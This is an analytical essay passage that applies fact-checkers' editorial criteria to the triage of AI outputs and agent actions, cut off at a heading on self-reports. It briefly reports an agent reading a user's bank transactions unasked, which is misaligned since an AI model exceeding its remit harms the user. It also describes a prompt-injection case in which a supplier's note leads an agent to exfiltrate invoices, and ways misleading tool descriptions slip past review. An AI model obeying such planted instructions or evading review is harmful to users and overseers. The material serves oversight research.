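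The investigators publish the result as a dossier. One dossier covered Uganda before the January 2021 election, when Twitter users were attaching popular hashtags to false stories about the opposition. Some of these stories used events from other countries. A fact-checker could have shown that any one of these events had happened elsewhere, but the investigators analysed many of the tweets together and so attributed the operation to supporters of the governing party, the National Resistance Movement.

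Advocacy can also make more claims verifiable by improving the data available to fact-checkers. An advocator in Kenya explained that until the 2019 census, fact-checkers there had to rely on estimates based on the 2009 census. Staff at the advocator's organisation therefore talk to the national statistics office, ministries and trade unions about which figures they need, such as better data on unemployment.

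Other advocators try to increase the number of fact-checkers. One was training journalists at regional news outlets in Germany, where only two organisations had signed the International Fact-Checking Network's code, and had built a community of more than 600. Others were helping newsrooms set up independent fact-checking desks in Ethiopia, where the state controls most of the media.

When a model keeps making the same mistake, AI developers have a similar choice. They can catch each bad output or fix the cause.

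### What fact-checkers may campaign for

Advocacy usually means taking sides, and fact-checkers' codes restrict that. The International Fact-Checking Network's code forbids signatories to support a party or candidate, or to take policy positions on anything except transparency and accuracy in public debate. Full Fact also has a legal duty to be impartial because it is a British charity. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, its trustees include supporters of Labour, the Conservatives and the Liberal Democrats.

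Full Fact (2025) gives an example of advocacy that stays within these limits. In September 2024, the Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, told his party's conference that returns of migrants had risen by 23%, a figure based on unpublished data. Full Fact raised this with the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics, and the Home Office released the data. Full Fact could ask for the data to be published without saying whether the government should return more people or fewer.

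The boundary is harder to draw when the campaign is about regulation. Full Fact (2026) calls for a new public body to coordinate responses to information crises, consistent labelling of AI-generated content, and a legal duty on large online services to improve their users' media literacy. All these proposals concern accuracy, but politicians disagree about how far the state should regulate what people see online. In its 2025 report, Full Fact urged the British government to resist the Trump administration's agenda when drafting laws on online safety and AI.

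Full Fact also has a financial interest in some of its recommendations. In the same 2025 report, Full Fact asked Meta not to abandon its fact-checking programme outside the United States, and Full Fact received £342,712 from that programme in 2025. It may well be right about the programme, but readers can't test such a recommendation as easily as a verdict on a statistic.

### Second-generation fact-checking

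Full Fact's *Fact checking doesn’t work (the way you think it does)* (2019), a joint statement with Africa Check and the Argentine organisation Chequeado, makes the case for going beyond publication. It starts from a blog post written after the 2008 American election, in which FactCheck.org said that journalists had checked facts more aggressively than ever but millions of voters "were bamboozled anyway". FactCheck.org consoled itself that things might have been worse if nobody had tried. The three organisations thought FactCheck.org could have written the same after the 2012 and 2016 elections.

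They gave two reasons why publishing verdicts can't correct the public's beliefs on a large scale. Fact-checkers reach too few people, since political campaigns outspend them by 100 to 1 or more at election time, and people dislike being corrected. The statement compares a fact-checker to someone who arrives late at a party where people are arguing about politics, says they have a PhD in the subject and corrects everyone.

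Full Fact says its most popular fact-check of 2025 had 104,450 readers, far fewer than would hear a claim on a national news programme. Even a fact-check that does reach people may be distorted along the way. In October 2024, Full Fact found that Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, was repeating false claims to users and naming Full Fact as the source, because it had taken the claims from Full Fact articles that refuted them. Amazon appears to have stopped those errors after Full Fact reported them, which publishing another article might not have achieved.

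The 2019 statement nevertheless defends publication. Fact-checks inform readers and usually correct their mistaken beliefs. They also make governments, newspapers and pressure groups more careful, because these groups want to avoid criticism. The statement calls this the "they know we check" effect. It describes organisations that rely only on these benefits as the first generation of fact-checkers.

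Second-generation organisations also act on what they publish. They ask for corrections, complain to standards bodies and press people not to repeat the error. They collect the evidence from their fact-checks for regulators, platforms and policymakers, and look for patterns and common causes that someone could change. They also try to build institutions with a lasting reputation for fairness. In 2018 and 2019, for example, Chequeado persuaded the Argentine president's office to hand over the sources for the annual State of the Union speech in advance.

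The three organisations were defending their own approach, and most of the achievements they list are activities, such as starting a regional network or developing school curricula. These show that a fact-checking organisation can do such work in very different countries, but not how many falsehoods the work prevented.

### Four ways to get a correction

Full Fact's *After we fact check* describes four ways to follow up a fact check. Staff can contact whoever made the claim, approach someone with influence over that person, such as a regulator, or apply pressure in public, for instance through the press. The fourth is longer-term work on policy and campaigns. Full Fact uses much the same criteria to choose which claims to pursue as it does to decide what to check.

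Even a direct request may take negotiation. In August 2019, several newspapers misreported a poll on Boris Johnson's suspension of Parliament, giving percentages of the people who had a view as if they were percentages of everyone asked. The *Daily Telegraph* offered to add a note at the bottom of its article. Full Fact pressed it to change the first two paragraphs instead, where more readers would see the correction, and the newspaper did so.

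A year later, newspapers ran headlines saying that flu was killing six times more people than coronavirus. They had misunderstood a release from the Office for National Statistics, which counted death certificates that mentioned "influenza and pneumonia", whether or not these were the underlying cause of death. *The Sun* and *The Spectator* added clarifications at Full Fact's request. Full Fact also spoke to the statistics office, whose later releases explained the difference, and this may have prevented similar errors in other articles.

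### The waiting-list error

Full Fact has used all four routes to stop people confusing cases with patients on National Health Service (NHS) waiting lists. In July 2024, the main English list contained about 7.6 million cases but only about 6.4 million people, according to Full Fact's *Wes Streeting overstated the number of people on the NHS waiting list*. Saying that 7.6 million people are waiting therefore overstates the number by almost a fifth. The mistake is understandable, because NHS England only began publishing an estimate of the number of people in November 2023.

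Direct requests for corrections have had some success. The Green Party corrected its 2024 election manifesto, and NHS England corrected one of its reports. In April 2025, Allison Gardner became the fifth MP of the current Parliament to correct, on request, an incorrect claim about the number of patients waiting, according to Full Fact's *Another MP corrects waiting list claim… but others still haven’t* (2025). But Full Fact's *MPs who have not corrected the record*, a public list that runs to April 2026, includes eight MPs who made incorrect claims about this number after the July 2024 election.

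One of them is Wes Streeting, who as health secretary told the Commons in February 2025 that the government had inherited a waiting list with 7.6 million people on it. Streeting knew the difference, because he had described both figures correctly in the foreword to an NHS plan a month earlier. Full Fact asked the health department and NHS England to help secure a correction. The department said it would recommend the phrase "cases where a patient is waiting" in future, but Streeting didn't correct the record. On 8 April, about four weeks after publishing the department's answer, Full Fact (2025) caught Streeting saying on Sky News that more than seven million people were on the list.

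The department's new wording was the kind of change at the source that second-generation fact-checkers seek, but its own minister did not use it on television. "Seven million people" is easier to say than the recommended phrase and sounds worse, which suits a politician who is blaming a previous government. Full Fact's *NHS England chair mixes up people and cases on the waiting list* reports that even the chair of NHS England made the mistake, at a health service conference.

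Full Fact calls the error a "zombie" claim because it keeps coming back however often someone refutes it. Full Fact can't tell whether its campaign is working just by counting examples, because politicians have more chances to make the mistake whenever waiting lists are in the news. It would also need to count how often they get the number right.

### How often people correct themselves

Over roughly the year to spring 2025, Full Fact challenged 119 claims and obtained 61 corrections, a success rate of about half. In all of 2025, it counted 74 corrections and clarifications, 23% more than in 2024. It didn't publish the number of requests alongside that total, so the rise may only mean that it asked more often.

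Politicians seem harder to persuade than newspapers. By the summer of 2023, only seven of the 37 MPs whom Full Fact had asked for corrections that year had made them. In March 2025, the industry minister, Sarah Jones, corrected a claim that international bodies expected Britain to have Europe's fastest-growing economy. Four other ministers who had made similar claims did not correct them, according to Full Fact.

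One investigation can lead to many corrections if a claim has spread through respectable sources. When Full Fact investigated the claim that Britain has the 12th largest "female health gap" in the world, the libraries of both Houses of Parliament, the Scottish government and two leading medical journals, *The Lancet* and the *BMJ*, all issued corrections. Many people had presumably trusted the figure because it appeared in one of these sources.

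A count of corrections gives a deleted tweet the same weight as a rewritten front-page story, and it doesn't measure how many people saw the correction. Full Fact also warns against using its list of MPs to compare individuals or parties, because it can't monitor everything politicians say.

### A new rule in Parliament

One reason for the poor response from MPs was that most of them had no proper way to correct the official record, Hansard. Ministers could submit a written correction, which Hansard linked to the original statement. Other MPs, including the leader of the opposition, could only raise a point of order in the chamber. Hansard did not link the point of order to the original statement, so someone reading the original debate would not see the correction.

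Full Fact began a campaign to change this in April 2022. It gave evidence to an inquiry by the Commons Procedure Committee and organised a petition that 50,000 people signed, according to Full Fact's *Parliamentary corrections system overhaul* (2024). The committee's *Correcting the record* (2023) recommended opening the ministers' system to all MPs and making corrections easier to find. The House agreed in October 2023, and on 16 April 2024 the Speaker announced that the new procedure was ready, as Hansard's *Tuesday 16th April 2024* (2024) records. In January 2025, the Liberal Democrat Helen Morgan became the first MP to use it after a request from Full Fact.

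Full Fact clearly contributed to this change, since the committee quoted its evidence at length. But the government had told the committee that it saw merit in extending the system, and the Scottish Parliament already allowed all its members to correct the record, so MPs might have made the change anyway, perhaps later.

The House of Commons Procedure Committee also rejected Full Fact's most ambitious proposal, which would have given the Speaker a role in dealing with MPs who failed to correct misleading statements. It thought existing procedures, such as debates and motions of censure, were enough. The reform therefore mainly helps MPs who want to correct their mistakes. Many of the MPs on Full Fact's list were ministers, who had been able to make formal corrections since 2007.

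### A warning letter to legislators

Fact-checking may also prevent some false claims, if politicians who expect a check take more care. Nyhan and Reifler (2014), in *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites*, tested this in an experiment before the American elections of November 2012. They picked nine states where PolitiFact had a local affiliate and randomly assigned 1,169 state legislators to three groups of about equal size.

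One group of legislators received three letters between late August and mid-October. The letters reminded them that PolitiFact was active in their state, described how a bad rating could damage their reputation and chances of re-election, and included two examples of PolitiFact's worst rating, "pants on fire". A placebo group received letters saying only that researchers were studying the accuracy of politicians' statements. This group accounted for the possibility that people behave differently merely because someone is studying them. The control group received no letters.

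Nyhan and Reifler chose state legislators partly because they get little press coverage, so one bad story matters more to them. They are also more likely than members of Congress to open their own mail.

From 24 August until election day, the researchers recorded which legislators received a PolitiFact rating of "half true" or worse. An assistant who didn't know who had received which letters also searched a news archive for articles that questioned a legislator's factual claims. The placebo letters made no significant difference, so Nyhan and Reifler combined that group with the controls:

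| Legislators criticised for accuracy | Warning letters | Placebo or no letters | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| By PolitiFact | 4 (1.0%) | 14 (1.8%) | 0.125 |
| In the news archive | 1 (0.3%) | 8 (1.0%) | 0.042 |
| By either | 5 (1.3%) | 22 (2.8%) | 0.028 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large, in the predicted direction, if the warning letters had no effect. On the combined measure, the letters cut criticism by about 55%. Nyhan and Reifler found no sign that legislators who received the letters spoke less or got less coverage.

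The result depends on very few people. Five of the warned legislators drew criticism, but about 11 would have if they had drawn it at the same rate as the others. A test that allowed for a difference in either direction would roughly double the p-value, to about 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The difference in PolitiFact ratings alone could easily be due to chance.

The experiment also measured criticism, which is only a rough guide to accuracy. Nyhan and Reifler acknowledge that legislators may have responded to the letters by making fewer specific claims. That would have protected them from fact-checkers without making them more truthful. Since every state in the experiment already had a PolitiFact affiliate, the study tested the effect of a reminder, which fact-checkers don't normally send. Full Fact's *What happens beyond a fact check?* (2020) reasonably called this kind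 of evidence promising but early.

If the effect is real, the value of a fact-check doesn't depend only on who reads it. A few checks could improve many statements that nobody checks, as long as politicians can't predict which ones fact-checkers will choose. This also weakens the argument from FactCheck.org's disappointment in 2008. Nyhan and Reifler point out that politicians might make more false claims without fact-checking, so the false claims they still make don't show that it fails.

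### The case for staying with claims

A verdict on a single claim sets out the evidence, so a reader who disagrees can point to the step they think is wrong. It can also appear within days, whereas the campaign for a new corrections procedure took two years.

Fact-checkers can demonstrate their impartiality by applying the same method to every party. If a fact-checking organisation campaigns for a new law, the law's opponents may come to see the organisation's verdicts as part of the campaign. However, fact-checkers who keep to single claims are also suspected of bias. Meta, for example, accused its American partners of bias in their work on individual posts.

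Campaigns also need evidence from individual fact-checks. Full Fact and its partners say that fact-checkers learn where misleading claims come from by checking them. Without dozens of examples of the waiting-list error, Full Fact would have had little to show the health department. An organisation that moved all its staff into campaigning would gradually lose this knowledge. It would also lose the threat of a bad rating, which a letter like Nyhan and Reifler's depends on.

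Perhaps the strongest argument for staying with claims is that the effects of advocacy are hard to attribute. If a newspaper changes a sentence soon after a fact-checker writes to it, the fact-checker probably caused the change. When Parliament changes a procedure, a committee, the government, officials and 50,000 petitioners may all deserve some credit. Fact-checkers who can't tell whether their campaigns work can't easily learn to run better ones, and may keep paying for campaigns that achieve nothing.

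But effects that are easy to see aren't necessarily large. Editors tend to favour reach over importance because they can count shares, and an organisation that judged its work by the number of corrections would have a similar bias. It would keep correcting politicians' claims about waiting lists and never ask whether the health service could publish its figures more clearly.

### Staff and money

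Nobody seems to have measured how fact-checking organisations divide their staff between the two kinds of work. Measuring this would be difficult where one person does both, as often happens in small teams. Some work also fits neither category neatly. In 2025, Full Fact and the Spanish organisation Maldita launched Prebunking at Scale, a project that looks for emerging false narratives so that fact-checkers can warn people before the narratives spread. It relies on monitoring individual claims, but its warnings are meant to prepare people for claims they haven't yet seen.

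Full Fact's income gives a rough idea of what shapes its balance between claim-centric and advocacy-centric work. Full Fact reports receiving £3,054,478 in 2025. Meta's share was for fact-checking on its platforms, and a European network of fact-checkers gave £259,726 for Prebunking at Scale. Individual donors and two foundations provided £886,692 in core funding, which isn't tied to a particular project. Funders therefore partly decide the balance, and Full Fact can't simply move their money to wherever it would do most good.

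Full Fact has since lost some of this money. Tobitt (2026), in *Cost cuts and new donors help Full Fact weather loss of £1m*, reports that Google ended its support after providing more than £1 million of Full Fact's £2.9 million income in 2024, directly or through funds it supported. The lost money included £443,482 for AI software that serves both kinds of work by finding new claims to check and repeated errors to correct.

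Grants have replaced Meta as the largest source of fact-checkers' revenue, with an average share of 46.2%, according to the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers* (2026). This could favour advocacy, because Meta paid for completed fact-checks, while a foundation may fund training or research. But an organisation that has to cut staff may give up its campaigns first and keep the daily fact-checks that readers expect. There seem to be no figures on which effect is stronger.

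No one has measured the best split between claim-centric and advocacy-centric work, which probably differs from one falsehood to another. Suppose an error recurs 50 times a year, and each case takes three hours to check and pursue. A campaign that takes 300 hours and halves the number of cases will save 75 hours a year, so it will take four years to save as much staff time as it used. It will be worth starting sooner if the error does serious harm, but it will never save that time if speakers ignore the change it achieves. Fact-checkers could record the hours, but they would still have to estimate how many errors would have stopped without a campaign.

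## Applying the editorial criteria to AI outputs and actions

The case for choosing AI outputs and actions in the way editors choose claims rests on five premises:

1. Reviewers are few and cases are many.
2. Cases differ in expected harm, which is the chance that something is wrong multiplied by the damage it would do.
3. Cheap signs reveal much of this difference before anyone opens the case.
4. A reviewer who opens a harmful case will usually catch the problem.
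5. The harm in the cases that nobody reviews is tolerable.

If all five hold, reviewers should rank cases by how much harm they expect an hour of review to prevent, and work down the list until they run out of time. Editors do something similar when they weigh reach against harm, though few would describe it this way.

With tens of millions of trajectories at OpenAI, cases clearly outnumber reviewers. It is less obvious that some cases are much more dangerous than others, or that anyone can tell which ones without much effort. If all cases were equally dangerous, or all looked alike from outside, reviewers could do no better than choosing at random.

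### How much cases differ

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's public interface for developers. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running code or sending a message. Anthropic had its model Claude score the risk of each call from 1, for actions with no consequences if something goes wrong, to 10, for actions that could do substantial harm. It then averaged the scores of similar calls. Routine checks on whether a computer system was working averaged 1.1, meeting reminders 1.7, installing fixes on live websites 3.6, and retrieving patients' medical records 4.4. The highest average, 6.0, was for attempts to plant disguised code that steals access keys, though Anthropic believes many of these were tests.

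Only 0.8% of the calls in the sample, about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible. A reviewer who checked only these would have less than a hundredth of the work. But irreversible actions aren't necessarily harmful. Anthropic's example is an email to a customer, and most such emails do no damage. Claude's scores are also only estimates, since privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying data.

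People don't seem to focus their oversight of AI on the hardest work at present. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Complex tasks aren't always the most dangerous, so this doesn't prove that people are watching the wrong cases. The gap may exist because it is impractical to approve each step of a task with hundreds of steps.

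An action can do much less harm if it can be undone. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) includes results for YoloFS, a file system that lets an agent reverse its own changes. In 102 runs of dangerous tasks, the agent reversed something in 66, and three of those ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 runs in which it reversed nothing. The agent chose when to reverse its changes, so the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways, but the gap is very wide. A file system also cannot undo actions outside it, such as sending a message that a stranger has already received.

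So the premise that cases differ looks safe.

### What a reviewer can tell in advance

The easiest sign to check is the type of action. According to *Shall We Approve?*, Claude Code doesn't send commands to its automated check if it classifies them as read-only. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, instead works in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where it can do little damage. Most of its actions there need no approval, and only the small fraction that would cross the sandbox's boundary get a review.

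A language model can also sort tools by what they can do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had three people label 120 tools by consequence, such as deleting, sending or spending. A model then labelled the same tools from their names, descriptions and input formats. On the 100 tools that Yan hadn't used to refine the instructions, the model agreed with people about the main consequence 90% of the time and about the complete set of labels 69% of the time.

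Yan then simulated a ban on each type of action. With the model's labels, the ban missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Referring uncertain cases to a person reduced the first figure to 11% and raised the second to 7%, but didn't help with tools that the model had mislabelled confidently. Yan had deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the error rate may be lower in ordinary use. But the tools' descriptions were honest, and someone trying to get a dangerous tool past the model would write a misleading one. The labels also describe the tool, not how it is used, so a tool for sending email gets the same label whether the agent is writing to one colleague or to ten thousand customers.

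Some actions look harmless because the danger is in the contents of a file that the reviewer isn't shown. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", a command developers run all the time. Approving it allows whatever code the file contains, which the prompt doesn't show. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, which reports on an online game about approving commands, discusses a request to read a settings file called .zshrc. Many developers keep access keys in that file, so the request would expose them, but it is less risky for developers who keep their keys elsewhere. A reviewer who sees only the command can't tell where the keys are.

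The danger may also be spread over several steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile some invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note cause the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved that recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file's name is unremarkable. Only someone who knows both the original instruction and where the file's contents came from can see that the agent shouldn't send it.

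Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse such requests, of which half were unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of every step | 32.5% | 38.6 seconds |
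| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The further gain from arranging it better could be due to chance, and it disappeared for violations that depended on several steps in sequence. Reviewers approved 7 out of 30 of these with each of the last two screens. Real users would probably do worse than the volunteers, who had reason to be suspicious because half the requests they saw were unsafe.

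The useful signs were therefore not especially quick or easy to use. Reviewers needed about twice as long to read them, and someone had to build software to trace where each file came from. When Hossain and colleagues tested their own software for this, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations.

Signs that are easy to check work better for choosing cases to review than for ruling them out. If an agent tries to delete records or send data outside the company, that is a good reason to look, but a familiar command isn't a good reason to assume all is well. Editors watch for larger narratives for the same reason, and the equivalent for an agent is to judge its whole sequence of actions instead of a single one.

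### Matching the criteria

Most of the editors' criteria have a fairly close counterpart:

| Criterion for claims | Counterpart for AI outputs and actions |
|---|---|
| Verifiability | Whether a reviewer can establish what happened and whether it was wrong |
| Prominence of the speaker | The system's permissions and its number of users |
| Spread | Exposure: how many people see an output, or how much an action touches |
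| Harm | Severity and irreversibility |
| Chance of a correction | Whether the reviewer can still stop or undo the action |
| Balance | Whether the reviewed cases cover different tasks, languages and users |
| The rule against amplification | None, as long as the review stays private |

An AI agent may have no audience and still deserve close attention, because its permissions allow it to act directly. An editor would ignore a person with one follower, but an agent with one user and the password to a hospital's database should be near the top of the review list. Reviewers can also look up an agent's permissions before it has done anything, whereas editors have to wait for share counts.

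The number of users is harder to interpret. When a minister makes a false claim on television, a million people hear it. A chatbot with a million users gives each of them a different answer, so a bad answer usually reaches one person. But the same error may appear in thousands of conversations, and a reviewer who measured exposure one answer at a time would judge none of those answers worth reviewing.

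Outputs and actions need separate estimates of exposure, because the effects of a coding agent's actions may never appear in its code, as *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out. A developer could read every line of a finished program and find nothing wrong even if the agent had copied a password to an outside server while writing it.

Harm from an AI system's actions is also more direct than harm from its answers. Cunliffe-Jones's questions about belief and motivation apply well to a chatbot's answer about whether two medicines are safe together, but not to an agent that deletes a database, because the data will be gone whatever anyone believes. There is less time to step in, and there are fewer people who might have second thoughts before the harm occurs. Irreversibility hardly features among the editors' criteria, but it may be the most important thing to know for someone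 who can stop an action beforehand.

Local knowledge matters in both fields. Sehat and colleagues heard that anti-vaccine rumours were a serious problem in the United States but less so in India, where the main problem was a shortage of vaccines. Similarly, deleting a table is routine in a test copy of a database but may be a disaster in the live one. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. They found that decisions about an agent's requests depended on the agent's environment and on the scope and risk of the action.

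Salerno and colleagues' participants also considered whether an action fitted the task. This criterion has no real equivalent in fact-checking, because editors don't ask whether anyone authorised a politician to talk about crime. With an agent, any step beyond the request is a warning sign, even when it looks helpful. In Yan's experiment, one agent read its user's recent bank transactions to help with a travel budget, although the user hadn't asked it to.

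The rule against amplification is the only criterion that doesn't apply, because a reviewer who privately reads a conversation doesn't spread it. Low exposure makes a case less urgent but not riskier to examine, so reviewers can investigate a strange failure the first time it appears. But review can intrude on users' privacy, a problem fact-checkers seldom face, because a reviewer at an AI company may be reading someone's account of an illness or a marriage.

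The same rule applies when a developer publishes a case. A report that reproduces the exact wording of a successful attack on an agent may teach others to repeat it. The developer could describe the problem without giving the wording, as careful fact-checkers do, or wait to publish until it has fixed the fault.

### The value of a review

These criteria pull in different directions, and editors weigh them by discussion. A team that reviews AI systems can make the weighing explicit with a simple rule:

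value of a review = p × H × d − c

Here p is the chance that the case contains a fault, H is the harm the fault would do, and d is the chance that a review prevents that harm. The burden of the review, c, includes the reviewer's time, any delay and the loss of privacy, and is measured in the same units as H. Severity, exposure and irreversibility all go into H, while verifiability and the chance of a correction affect d.

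The factor d is easy to forget, because a dangerous case seems worth reviewing even if the review won't help. AWS's developer guidance, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, accounts for d by recommending that an agent be paused only where a person's judgement changes the outcome.

Suppose a team has 120 reviewer hours and two piles of work, one of database commands that agents want to run and one of research reports that an AI system has written. All the inputs in this table are invented:

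| | Database commands | Research reports |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 1,000 | 20 |
| Chance of a fault (p) | 0.002 | 0.2 |
| Harm from a fault (H) | 5,000 units | 500 units |
| Chance that review averts it (d) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Time per review | 0.1 hours | 2 hours |
| Harm averted per review | 8 units | 60 units |
| Harm averted per hour | 80 units | 30 units |

Reviewing everything would take 140 hours, so the team has to leave something out. It would avert more harm by starting with the commands, even though ranking cases one by one would put the reports first. Checking a report averts far more harm than checking a command, but it takes as long as checking 20 commands. If the team starts with the commands, it will finish them in 100 hours and have time for ten reports, averting 8,600 units of harm in all. If it starts with the reports, it will have time for only 800 commands and avert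 7,600 units.

The cost c gives the same order if the team values its time correctly. An hour is worth what it could have achieved elsewhere, which in this example is the 30 units averted by an hour of checking reports. Checking a command therefore takes time worth 3 units and averts 8. Checking a report takes time worth 60 units and averts 60, so it breaks even.

The order depends heavily on d, and the reports come first if d for the database commands drops below 0.3. In a trial by Anthropic, people caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, according to Unless' *approval is not oversight*. If d for the database commands falls from 0.8 to 0.136 and everything else stays the same, the commands yield only 13.6 units an hour. Starting with the reports then averts 2,288 units, compared with 1,960 for starting with the commands.

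The 1,000 commands still carry an expected 10,000 units of harm, and a team that can't avert it by reading them needs some other safeguard. The value of 0.6 for the reports is also a guess. If reviewers caught only a quarter of the harm in reports, reviewing them would avert 12.5 units an hour, and the commands would come first again.

The chance of a fault is hard to estimate when faults are rare. If one command in 500 is faulty, a team that carefully examines 500 commands has about a 37% chance of finding no faults, and might then conclude that the commands are safe. The harm H can be overestimated, because anyone who imagines a terrible enough outcome can make H so large that a case goes to the top of the list, however unlikely the outcome is. The formula doesn't help a team decide how many leaked medical records are as bad as one lost database, so the team needs to agree on a scale beforehand.

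### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed two family members at home and six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, before committing suicide. OpenAI had reviewed and banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier but hadn't told the police.

Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025 (O'Leary, 2026). Human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the matter to the police. O'Leary said OpenAI banned the account but did not find "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral.

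O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible. They now allow for the possibility that someone planning violence won't mention the target, means and timing to a chatbot. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*.

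How OpenAI reached its decision is in dispute. The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026), drawing on reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the conversations and some recommended contacting the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. Seven victims' families sued OpenAI and Altman in April. Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) describes thirty more complaints, filed on 2 September by people who were present at the shooting. The complaints allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and that officials responsible for public relations overruled them. OpenAI denies this. Its chief strategy officer said that the official named in the complaints took no part in the decision and that public relations weren't a factor.

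No court appears to have ruled on these allegations. OpenAI has asked the American court to dismiss the lawsuits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The province has also sued the company for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

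Out of hundreds of millions of users, the automated system successfully selected one who went on to kill, and people read the conversations in that user's first account. The dispute is about what they should have done next. This falls under d in the formula, which combines the chance that a reviewer notices a danger with the chance that the organisation then acts in a way that prevents the harm. Better triage raises neither chance. Selection failed later, when the attacker opened a second account and OpenAI found it only after the attacker's name had become public.

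An editor normally publishes the result of a check, but at OpenAI a case had to pass one threshold to reach a reviewer and a much higher one to reach the police. A high threshold for referral spares people who are writing fiction or venting anger from a visit by armed officers, but it also lets some real threats through. If, hypothetically, one in 2,000 accounts flagged for violence belonged to a future attacker, referring all of them would report 1,999 other people to the police for each attacker. Even that might be right if the police could sort the reports quickly, since an attack could kill several people.

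This threshold is hard to set from a case that became well known because it ended in killing. Anyone judging the threshold would also need to know how many accounts with similar conversations OpenAI had banned, and how many of those users never hurt anyone. Even with a referral, the police might not have been able to prevent the attack. But OpenAI has said it would refer the same account today, which amounts to admitting that it now considers the old threshold too high.

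OpenAI was free to use either threshold. When The Next Web published its article in April, Canada had no law requiring AI companies to report threats. In February, the premier of British Columbia, David Eby, had called for a single national threshold.

The case differs from most human review of AI because the reviewers were judging the user's conduct rather than the model's answers. The lawsuits also make claims about ChatGPT. One, filed in March by a victim's mother, alleges that ChatGPT gave the attacker information and guidance for planning the killings. The conversations aren't public, so outsiders can't yet assess that allegation.

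### Selecting by category of use

Lawmakers can also decide in advance that certain uses of AI need human attention, without estimating the danger of each case. The European Union's AI Act, for example, classes some uses as high-risk, such as sorting job applications, along with AI systems that are part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the makers of these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on the companies that provide the systems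 and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of this bias.

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to review every output. It comes closest for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. Unless waived, the rule requires review of every identification someone intends to act on, regardless of the system's confidence.

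None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes, but the EU postponed them that July. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

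With a fixed category, unlike a ranking, everyone knows in advance which systems are covered, and a company can't escape the duty by giving its own product a low estimate of p. But routine and alarming cases in the category get the same treatment, and the category leaves out dangers that aren't on the list. The EU's list of high-risk uses, for example, doesn't include ordinary chatbot conversations like those in the Tumbler Ridge case.

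People who set rules by category may also put off deciding whether to allow an action. Yan asked 35 people to write a rule for each of four types of action by an AI assistant, such as spending money or deleting something. Each rule could allow the action, forbid it or have the assistant ask each time. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. During a simulated day, the assistant attempted seven actions that went beyond its instructions. When it asked these participants for permission, they agreed 67% of the time, compared with 40% in a group that had written no rules and was asked to approve every action.

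The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because people who wrote rules were asked only about actions their rules didn't already allow or forbid. Still, the rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to about 11 without making people more careful with the rest.

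## What an AI system says about itself

Editors turn down claims that no evidence can settle. Applied to an AI system's self-reports, that test gives different answers depending on what the report is about:

| Kind of self-report | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | "I ran the tests" | Logs of commands and changed files |
| Reasoning | "I chose this supplier because it was cheapest" | Experiments on the model |
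| Confidence | "I'm 90% sure" | A record of how often such answers are right |
| Inner states | "I find this distressing" | Nothing that researchers agree on |

### Conduct

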